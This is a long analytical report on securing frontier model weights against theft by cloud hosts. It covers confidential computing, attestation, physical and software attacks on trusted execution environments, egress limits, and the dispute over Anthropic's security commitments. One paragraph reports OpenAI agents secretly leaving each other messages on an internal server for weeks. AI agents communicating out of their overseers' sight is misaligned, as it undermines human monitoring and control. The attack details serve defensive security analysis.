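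Their most specific claims about buildings concern sabotage. After visiting a data centre with former special forces soldiers in November 2024, they reported that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion site for at least six months. The shutdown would seriously harm the host and its customers, but it wouldn't give anyone the weights.

Existing data centres are also hard to make more secure. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching RAND's SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators can build new, highly secure sites today with proven technologies. The two views are compatible, and both imply that a host can't simply upgrade the ordinary sites where it already serves models.

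### Claims that weights have already been stolen

The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 people for their report, including AI researchers, former spies and data centre executives. They told TIME that in the process they learned that attackers had hit an AI data centre of a leading US technology company and stolen intellectual property. They also heard of an attack on a critical component at a similar site, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded.

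Outsiders can't verify the theft, because the brothers haven't published the company's name, the date, the method or what the attackers took. "Intellectual property" could equally mean weights, source code or the design of the data centre. The company may also have been training its own models there, in which case nobody stole anything from an outside host. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. His comments make such a theft plausible but don't confirm that this one happened.

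Harris and Harris also repeat a broader claim from their earlier research, which ended in early 2024. According to people inside the AI labs, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. These employees may have seen evidence that isn't public, or they may have been passing on a suspicion. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was "probably" spying on all its work.

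To support this, Harris and Harris list public cases, including the Google engineer, the fake emails to OpenAI employees and the stolen Microsoft key. None of these is a reported theft of model weights. Harris and Harris also write that the Microsoft key gave hackers full access to encrypted data on cloud servers, a broader claim than the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding about email accounts.

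The absence of visible copies of a lab's model isn't good evidence that its weights are safe. A security official at one lab reportedly wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The Harris brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that this puzzled them, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it. But a claim that such a theft has happened would then need evidence other than a visible copy, and they haven't made any public.

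The loss of model weights reported at Fireworks AI in October 2026 is closer to the case at issue, but the reports do not establish that the lost weights included those of any frontier model. Neither this breach nor any incident above is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from a host.

### Whether large hosts are the weaker party

Large cloud providers can answer much of this concern, because they have defended themselves against foreign intelligence services for well over a decade, longer than most AI developers have existed. Google rebuilt its identity system after a Chinese group broke into the company in 2009, and investigators have since linked that group to Storm-0558. Microsoft has put more engineers on its security programme alone than most AI developers employ. Microsoft and Google also pay outsiders six-figure rewards for reporting serious flaws, whereas Nanos and colleagues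 knew of only one smaller AI cloud, Together, that paid anything.

Developers have serious weaknesses too. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI discovered this more than seven weeks later, after the agents had overloaded the server, according to the same account. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers about two flaws that would have let someone steal model weights, and said one stayed open for months after it was reported internally. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and didn't reflect its current security.

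Stealing email is also much easier than stealing weights. People need to read their email from anywhere, so an email service has to accept connections from the whole internet, but a weight store can refuse connections from all but a few machines. If an email averages 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 from the State Department come to 6 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 160 times that size. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, but much larger transfers from a few guarded machines would have been easier to notice.

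But this advantage depends on someone watching the transfers, and Microsoft missed both the theft of its key and the forged tokens. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to change which machines can connect, or turn off the alerts. The email breach is weak evidence that hackers could have taken weights from Azure in 2023, but it is stronger evidence that a large provider can lose a critical secret without noticing.

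The argument from size and experience doesn't apply when a developer adds a small AI cloud to its existing hosts, since that cloud may have neither. Harris and Harris found no common standard for data centre security, and wrote that operators usually do what their customers' contracts require. A large developer can therefore get better protection than a host's other customers if it asks for that protection and can check that the host provides it.

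## Protecting the weights from the firm that hosts them

A developer can ask its host for guards, logs and staff vetting, but some of the host's employees can still reach the machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent anyone with that access from stealing the weights. The model runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor stops the machine's operating system and administrators from reading the memory inside it.

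*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for serving large models this way. The two firms assume that an attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the host's machines, network and storage. A design that works under this assumption protects the weights from both a dishonest host and a hacker who has taken over an honest one.

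Ideally, the host would run the model without anyone decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible, but it is several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential computing is meant to keep that place very small.

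### From the encrypted file to the answer

The developer first encrypts the weights with a data key, K, and uploads the result to the host's storage. The host then starts the protected area and loads into it the program that will later decrypt and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so both firms can read its source code and check that it doesn't leak anything. They also need to check the finished program, because whoever builds it could add something that isn't in the source code. To do this, each firm can build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

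The next step is attestation, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and the software beneath it, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The signed statement also includes a public key, P, that the program has just created. Anyone can use P to encrypt a message, but only the program can decrypt it.

The host passes the statement to the developer's key service, a system that stores keys and decides who may use them. The key service makes three checks, which Bicakci lists. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker, the fingerprint must match the approved program, and the statement must answer a fresh challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old one. If the statement passes, the key service encrypts K with P and sends it back. In outline, the host handles three items:

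stored file = Encrypt(K, weights)

statement = Sign(chip's key; fingerprint, P, challenge)

reply = Encrypt(P, K)

The host can't read the weights from any of them. The program decrypts the reply, uses K to decrypt the weights and starts answering requests. Its only connection to the outside is a narrow channel to software on the host's machine, and the agreed code sends only what inference requires through that channel.

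| Step | What the host can still see | What the host can stop or spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights arrive | The size of the file and the time of each update | It can delete the file, or keep a copy in case the key leaks later |
| The protected area starts | The program | It can refuse to start it, or load a different program, which changes the fingerprint |
| The chip signs its statement | The statement | It can block the statement, but needs a certified key to forge one |
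| The key service releases the key | The size and timing of the encrypted messages | It can block the messages; if it runs the key service, it can also use the key |
| The program decrypts the weights and runs the model | Power use, timing and some patterns of memory use | It can switch the machine off or attack the hardware |
| Answers leave | The amount of traffic, and the text too unless customers encrypt their requests for the protected area | It can slow or cut the connection |

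### Who runs the key service

The most convenient place for the developer to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the rules of a service it runs and decrypt the weights. A hacker with a stolen administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rule that governs the key.

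A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, perhaps at another provider. The developer then has to build a secure service, connect it to the host over an outside network and check attestations correctly. A mistake in that check could let an attacker's program pass as the approved one.

The developer can also run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. This is hard on some current systems because their protected areas have no permanent storage, so the key service may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

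The developer also has to keep its list of approved programs up to date. If it replaces a flawed program but leaves the old one on the list, an attacker can load the old program, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. None of this protects stray copies of the weights, such as an unencrypted checkpoint left over from training.

### Models spread over many chips

Large models run mainly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. Nvidia's H100 can receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, turn off its debugging functions and sign its own attestation. If an accelerator lacks such features, the developer can attach it to a protected area on the main processor. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, which makes some attacks possible.

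A frontier model needs many accelerators, but the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover the connections between accelerators. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia encrypts the links between GPUs in one protected group, and the largest such group is a single rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Traffic between racks doesn't get this protection, and a single unprotected machine breaks the security guarantee for the whole system.

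This is a bigger problem for training, which uses thousands of processors, than for serving. Even if each GPU had only the 80 gigabytes of memory of an H100, the 72 GPUs in a rack would hold about 5.8 terabytes, several times the size of a one-terabyte model. A developer could therefore run many separate copies, each within its own rack.

The weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU reads them so often that decrypting them each time would be too slow. Nvidia restricts which software can read this memory, but Jain and colleagues argue that someone who probes the hardware directly could still recover the weights. They don't demonstrate this on a protected GPU, and it would be difficult because the memory is in the same package as the processor and has no slot where an attacker could insert a device.

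Confidential computing also slows the model down, by roughly 10 to 20 percent according to two earlier studies that Jain and colleagues cite. If each request occupies the processors for that much longer, a developer needs 10 to 20 percent more processors to serve the same customers. That is expensive, but probably affordable for a model whose theft would be very harmful. The figure may not hold for a frontier model spread over dozens of chips, because the encrypted links between them add work. Gekker and colleagues list rigorous measurements across different hardware and models as work still to be done.

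### What is in use

Developers can already buy most of the parts. AWS, Google and Microsoft all rent out protected areas on ordinary processors, and Nvidia sells GPUs with the protections described above. Azure also has a confidential inference service. Bicakci reports that it runs a language model inside a machine protected by Intel's technology and lets outsiders verify which model and software it has approved. The AI developer Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, this product hides prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure.

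These products are mainly for customers who worry about their own data. Azure's service is weak evidence about protecting weights from a host, because Microsoft is both the host and the operator. AWS's Mantle system has the same weakness, because AWS writes Mantle's software.

The public evidence on confidential inference for frontier model weights mostly describes work in progress. Anthropic wrote in *Confidential inference trusted VMs*, which introduced the design, that it was "researching and building" the technology, and gave weight security as one of its two main reasons. Gekker and colleagues reported that by early 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working on confidential inference for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic were doing the same for AWS. Gekker and colleagues also called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". Companies still struggle to manage keys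 at scale, to monitor machines they can't look into and to investigate an incident without reading the protected memory.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Jain and colleagues write that most inference today runs without confidential computing. A developer may use it for its best models without disclosing it, but nobody has shown publicly that a host can't read a frontier model's weights.

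### Physical attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on protected processors that require physical access to the machine. The attack with the broadest reach, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), uses a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

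The attack worked on recent server processors from both Intel and AMD. On Intel's, the researchers recovered a key that lets an attacker sign false attestations. A developer's key service would accept one and send the data key to an unprotected machine. The attacker could then use that key to decrypt the weights file, instead of reading a terabyte of weights through the device.

The researchers defeated Nvidia's protection in a different way, without breaking the GPU itself. They passed its attestation check with a genuine statement from another computer while their own workload ran unprotected. The GPU's attestation is only useful if the developer can tell which machine the GPU is in, which depends on the main processor's statement.

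Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. AMD has made an exception before, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw, even though that attack also requires physical access and is also out of scope.

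Software updates can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail, because the encryption is built into the processor. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated the same. An older Intel system for personal computers resisted such attacks by changing the encryption every time it wrote to memory. Intel dropped this from the server version when it expanded the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) still concluded that a fix would require new hardware.

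The makers reasonably argue that they designed these processors for guarded data centres, where an outsider can't easily open a server. *TEE Anchor* also notes that such sites are harder to attack. But the argument assumes that the firm guarding the data centre is honest, and Chuang and colleagues write on their poster that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." TEE.fail requires control of the machine's operating system as well as physical access, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out. A host has both, which a burglar rarely would.

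A developer can make the attack harder. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users verify which data centre a processor is in, or accept attestations only from a list of known processors. A stolen key from a hobbyist's computer would then be useless. But neither measure stops a host that is itself the thief, because the approved processors are in its own data centre, where it can tamper with them.

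Confidential computing still stops many easier thefts and greatly improves protection against the intrusions that hosts have suffered. If the developer controls the key service, neither a remote administrator nor a hacker who has taken over the control plane can read the memory with ordinary tools. A lone technician can install a device but may not control the operating system, in which case the theft needs several employees or an order from management, and leaves physical evidence.

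According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires protected areas at SL4 and SL5 to include defences against physical attacks. A processor whose maker puts those attacks out of scope doesn't meet that requirement by itself, so the developer would have to add tamper-resistant enclosures or other physical protection.

### Attacks through software the host controls

Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one that uses the firmware that starts up the server, which cloud providers control. The researchers found that malicious firmware could skip a step that locks part of the memory system, and so get around AMD's protection. This is more serious for a developer than an attack AMD never claimed to stop, because AMD's technology is supposed to withstand a dishonest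 host that misuses its firmware.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates another software attack, on AMD's older Milan server processors. The attack extracts a root secret from which the processor derives its attestation key. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine appear fully updated. A later update wouldn't make the processor trustworthy again, so a careful developer would take it off the list of accepted machines.

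A host may also learn something by watching how a protected machine uses its memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this kind of leak to recover users' prompts from machines protected by Intel. Most deployments leave such leaks out of their threat model, and AMD, in its own document titled *TDXRay*, calls the techniques known and out of scope for its products. Prompts are far smaller than weights, and the order in which a program looks up words reveals the prompt directly. The attack therefore endangers customers' privacy, but it is weak evidence that a host could copy a whole model this way.

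Against the strongest attackers, experts envision using the sealed module that RAND calls for at SL5, now known as a secure weight module. Gekker and colleagues expect it to have far fewer parts to attack than a protected area on an ordinary processor, which relies on dozens of components. They want it to reduce performance by less than 10 percent, but consider it several years from production. Leading firms estimate that just developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation.

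### Trusting the chip's maker

Attestation works only if the chip's maker is honest and competent. The developer trusts a chip's attestation because the maker certified the key that signed it. The developer can't use attestation to check the root of trust, which consists of this key and the hardware that protects it. If the maker lost control of its certification keys, or a government forced it to certify a false key, an unprotected machine could pass attestation.

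The developer still gains from moving its trust from the host to the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia don't run the cloud provider's data centres, so a maker that issued a false certificate would need someone else to obtain the encrypted weights. Suppose a host has a 2 percent chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, and a 1 percent chance of being able to get a false certificate. If the two are independent, the risk of theft by this route that year is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 percent. The calculation leaves out physical attacks, which could be more likely than a dishonest maker.

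Clouds that use the same processor share any flaw in its root of trust. A developer that accepts processors from two makers has more designs to check, and if either maker's processor can unlock the model, an attacker needs to break only one of them.

### When the host designs the chip

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, and rent them to AI developers, including Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues recommend that confidential computing projects use the existing features of hardware including Trainium, Nvidia's H100 and Amazon's Nitro system. But if Amazon designs the chip, certifies its key, writes its firmware and runs the data centre, an attestation is only Amazon's assurance about its own system.

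In the example above, a dishonest host could then obtain a false certificate without an outside maker's help, so the risk could rise from 0.02 percent back towards 2 percent. A physical attack might also be easier for a firm that knows the chip's complete design.

Such an attestation still has some value because large companies can keep the people who hold the certification keys apart from those who run the data centres. A technician or cloud administrator then couldn't forge an attestation alone, and a hacker who had broken into the control plane might not reach the certification system. The protection fails mainly if senior management orders the theft or if the separation isn't enforced in practice.

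Pairing the host's own accelerator with another company's processor doesn't solve the problem. The main processor next to a TPU or a Trainium chip may come from Intel or AMD, in which case its attestation has a root of trust independent of the host. But the weights have to enter the accelerator to be used, and the processor's maker can vouch only for the program that sends them there, not for what the accelerator does with them.

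Outside inspection helps more. Amazon designed Nitro, the system that runs AWS's virtual machines, so that its own operators cannot access customers' machines, and it guarantees this in its service terms. Outsiders can rarely verify such a claim, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023. A review like this covers one version of a design at one time. For a TPU or a Trainium chip, a developer would also want to know that the installed chip matches the reviewed design, and that someone other than the host controls at least part of the certification process.

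Gekker and colleagues similarly write that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in current protected areas, and that a secure weight module for frontier models may need a different arrangement. One possibility is to require two firms to sign each certificate, so that neither Google nor Amazon could create a valid one alone.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM, released in June 2026, is a cheaper approach that runs on existing GPUs without special hardware. It scatters the weights in memory rather than encrypting them, so a thief who copies the GPU's memory gets the pieces but doesn't know their order.

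Jain and colleagues consider three attackers. One attaches a device to the connection between the main processor and the GPU, another reads GPU memory from a different machine in the data centre, and the third uses another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network. All three obtain raw data without the records that show which part of the model it belongs to. With ordinary serving software, the lack of records hardly matters, because the weights are stored in long, orderly blocks from which an attacker can work out the model's structure.

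CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the pieces of each layer across physical memory addresses. It can scatter them again while the model runs. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces, so the model's answers don't change. CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows a thief who uses the same connection.

The researchers tested CloakLM on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, by trying different orders until the output was right. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM didn't measurably slow answers, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

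The test of the attached device is less convincing because Jain and colleagues lacked the necessary hardware and simulated the traffic the device would have recorded. They also used a small classifier instead of a language model. CloakLM reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing between two answers.

CloakLM offers little protection against the host itself. It relies on the operating system, the drivers and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) being trustworthy. On a rented virtual machine the host runs the hypervisor, so a dishonest host could read the map along with the weights. CloakLM may stop a neighbouring customer or a technician who has only a recording device, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the host's software can defeat it.

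CloakLM is meant to make rebuilding a model more expensive than training a new one, and an eight-hour test can't establish that it does. A state that had copied a frontier model could spend months trying to reconstruct it and might find a better method than trying one order after another. CloakLM is still worth considering where confidential computing isn't available, since it adds little overhead and makes two published attacks much harder. Developers can also use it alongside Nvidia's confidential computing, which leaves the weights readable in GPU memory.

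### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also slow down a theft with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a system. Anthropic says it uses one. At 10 megabits a second, copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

| Amount copied | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
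| 100 gigabytes | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |

The second row matters because RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the full size.

A chatbot can work under such a limit because text takes little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, 10 megabits a second carries about 300,000 tokens a second, although formatting uses some of this capacity. The limit is harder to apply to a service that sends out video, or to a connection that a developer uses to copy new models to its data centres.

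A nine-day delay helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. A cautious thief might use a tenth of the permitted speed, hide the data among ordinary answers and finish in 93 days. A thief with access to 20 sites, each with its own limit, could copy a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours. The developer therefore needs to add up the traffic from all its sites and compare the total with what its customers should be receiving.

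The limit also has to be somewhere the thief can't change or bypass it. If the host's network equipment enforces it, the host's administrators can raise it or send the data by another route, and the developer may see nothing unusual in its own records. If the developer enforces it in software on a rented machine, the host can copy the stored files or the machine's memory without going through that software.

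Confidential computing solves part of this problem. The developer can write the limit into the program in the protected area, which makes it part of the fingerprint. If the host changed the limit, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. But a thief who found a flaw in the program might get past the limit and reach the weights at the same time, so a separate limit on the network is still worth having.

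Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A technician could copy a terabyte to a portable drive over a fast internal connection in 13 minutes, or remove the disk that stores the weights. If the disk contains only encrypted weights, the technician would still need to get the key from the key service or from a machine running the model.

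## Whether a host's staff count as insiders: the dispute over Anthropic's commitments

A developer that can't fully protect its weights from its hosts can still say publicly which thieves it promises to stop. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking this policy, because its cloud providers could steal Claude from their own data centres. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the exchange was about whether someone who works for Amazon, Google or Microsoft can be an "insider" under the policy.

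### What Anthropic promised

The policy sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels, although ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names and are meant to stop similar attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on putting ASL-3 into effect, which describes measures ranging from access controls to monitoring and audits. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to evaluate whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then lists these attackers in a passage that Habryka quotes.

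| Attacker | Status under ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations | In scope |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | In scope |
| Internal employees | In scope, subject to the limits on insiders below |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process model weights ("basic insider risk") | In scope |
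| Insiders who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time ("sophisticated insider risk") | Out of scope |
| Insiders whom a state has compromised | Out of scope |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws | Out of scope |

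Anthropic excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders in an update of 14 May 2025. It said it left out the targeted state programmes and the ten or so other actors because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer with permanent access to the serving machines counts as a sophisticated insider even if unskilled, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as a basic one. Most of the dispute arises because the definition doesn't specify who employs the insider.

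Another clause requires Anthropic to document how models that run on a partner's machines will meet the criteria, even though the partner "may have a different set of safeguards". This extends the standard to copies that another firm holds, but doesn't settle which attackers the standard covers there.

### Habryka's argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and no exception covers those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
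2. Claude's weights run in these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against some of the attackers it promised to keep out.

Habryka's argument is valid, but some of its premises are stronger than others. The weakest is his claim that the three companies are not among the ten or so powerful non-state actors the policy excepts. He argues that the theft would have no state behind it and would need no new attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten. But the policy describes what these actors are capable of, so it doesn't matter whether they would need that ability for this particular theft. It also requires state-level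 resources *or* backing, and it is hard to name ten private organisations with more resources for hacking than Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In the exchange, though, neither Anthropic employee used this defence, and both relied on the exception for insiders instead.

The second premise is fairly well supported for Amazon and Google, but Microsoft's machines weren't yet running Claude in Foundry. Habryka wrote in a postscript that the Microsoft partnership probably made the violation much worse, because he understood that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies' and thus open to many more thieves. He said he was not confident of this. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings partly support his view of Microsoft's security, but that matters only once Claude runs in Microsoft's data centres.

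An executive's support matters in the third premise because it removes the usual obstacles. The team could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new Claude server so that the weights arrive on a different machine. Habryka thinks Anthropic probably has no cameras in these data centres and no access logs that the provider couldn't alter. Even if it had both, Anthropic would have to take the provider's word for where the servers were and how they were connected.

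For the fourth premise, he cites the paper on confidential inference that Anthropic published. Most of its recommendations were not standard practice, and he infers that the data centres Anthropic uses didn't meet them.

Another participant objected that nobody can simply walk up to a cloud server and read it, citing AWS's Nitro system. NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim to keep its own staff out. Habryka conceded that a person "can't just walk up", but he thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights unencrypted.

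Physical attacks such as TEE.fail give Habryka's position some support, although TEE.fail didn't attack Nitro. The objection is more convincing when the attacker is a lone technician than when it is a company acting on its executives' orders, since Amazon designs Nitro and could change it. The objection also depends on AWS being representative of every competent cloud provider, which is a generous assumption.

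### How likely such a theft would be

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Neither guess was based on data. The year ended in November 2026. Even if nobody made an attempt, that would be only weak evidence against the second guess, which implied a 94 percent chance of a year without one.

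Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero, because such a theft would very probably be a felony, could send executives to prison, and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka answered that executives do sometimes commit crimes under pressure. He cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and thought Volkswagen had much less to gain from that than Microsoft would from such a theft.

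He also described a situation in which the theft might be profitable. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the theft is worthwhile if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of that value. With a 50 percent chance, the limit falls to 6 percent. The result depends almost entirely on how easily someone would notice the theft, and the calculation leaves out the executives' fear of prison.

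None of this decides whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the policy lists kinds of attackers but not how much they want to steal from Anthropic. Habryka points out that if the policy covers corporate espionage teams at all, it would be odd to leave out those at the three large companies with the most to gain from Claude. He complained that Anthropic's written policy didn't match what it did, though he didn't think its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

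He was not even sure that strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world. A company may hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that competitors can steal, which could slow the race between developers. Governments could also inspect a stolen copy for dangers that its developer had kept secret. He called this a terrible way to audit a company but doubted that a better one would be available soon. This argument leaves out what a criminal could do with a stolen copy.

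### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He would not discuss specific partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. If so, he would accept that Anthropic was in compliance, though he was sceptical of a bare assurance. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May update dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

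Clinton's two answers are consistent, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. If ASL-3 does not cover threats from people with access to the serving machines, and those people include a host's staff, Anthropic can fully apply the standard in every cloud without protecting the weights from the people who run those clouds.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. At the time, his main worry was that individuals or small groups of terrorists would get hold of a model. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would deal with that, and he didn't think theft by a cloud provider added much to the danger.

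Karnofsky's account of the standard's purpose is sensible, since Google already has its own frontier models and stealing Claude would do little to help it build a chemical weapon. But the policy lists corporate espionage teams as attackers in their own right, without mentioning terrorism, and his reasoning would justify leaving out almost all of those teams. A stolen copy at Google would also give criminals another copy to steal.

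### Authorized access and physical access

Karnofsky supported his reading of "insider" with a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He thought it natural to group together people with authorized access, wherever they work. They are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

Habryka answered that he had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that all took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Claude and Google's Gemini gave the same reading when he showed them the policy. Their answers are weak evidence. According to Gemini's answer, the policy specifically defines insiders as internal employees, but the definitions Habryka quotes refer only to access. RAND's report doesn't settle the matter either. Someone in the discussion searched it and found that it almost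 always refers to employees, but one passage gives "company employees" only as an example of an insider threat.

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most people covered by the definition would be inside Anthropic, because he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights.

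Habryka objected that authorization was irrelevant, since a thief is by definition willing to do something unauthorized. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and a data centre executive has that access without permission to look at the weights. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy used that wording.

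This clarification helped Habryka's case. If only people with permission to access the weights count as sophisticated insiders, the exception no longer covers theft by a data centre manager without that permission. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was "not personally confident of that".

Habryka was surprised that anyone at a cloud provider had authorized access. He wondered whether Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, counted as sophisticated insiders, and whether Anthropic would then see nothing wrong if one of them downloaded Claude to a personal computer. Karnofsky answered that an attack outside the standard's scope can still be a security incident. Habryka accepted this, and noted that permission to run a model needn't include permission to copy it to new machines or work on it without extensive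 logging. They still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments.

### What each reading implies

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Number of people, as Habryka estimates it | A host's executive without permission to access the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at Anthropic with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100 | In scope |
| Anyone, at any firm, with access to those systems | 2,000 to 3,000 | Out of scope |
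| Anyone, at any firm, with authorized access to the weights | Hundreds, perhaps only tens, with both opportunity and motive | In scope |

If insiders are only Anthropic's own people, Anthropic has promised to protect against its hosts' espionage teams, unless those teams fall under the exception for powerful non-state actors. It would then need technical protection that works even against the owner of the data center. There was no public evidence that it had such protection in 2025, so on this reading Habryka was probably right. Most readers would also understand the policy this way. A customer who reads that Anthropic guards against corporate espionage but not against its most trusted insiders will not guess that those insiders include Google's executives.

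If anyone with access to the systems counts as an insider, whoever employs them, Anthropic met its commitment on this point. This reading has a serious drawback, because the exception for insiders grows with every data centre that Anthropic adds. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic could even send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies, with a request not to use them, and still comply. Karnofsky's distinction between the policy's scope and a security incident partly addresses this, since Anthropic would presumably object, but the transfer still wouldn't breach the policy.

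Karnofsky's reading is the most reasonable of the three as a way to classify threats, because people with permission do pose a special problem. But it still requires Anthropic to be highly protected against all the other staff at its hosts. Whether Anthropic meets that requirement is a question of fact, which depends on barriers such as Nitro, how the hosts configure their machines, and measures that neither Clinton nor Karnofsky described. Habryka offered to bet on the meaning of the text, with 75 percent confidence that a neutral third party would side with him, but such a bet would not have settled whether a data centre manager could take the weights.

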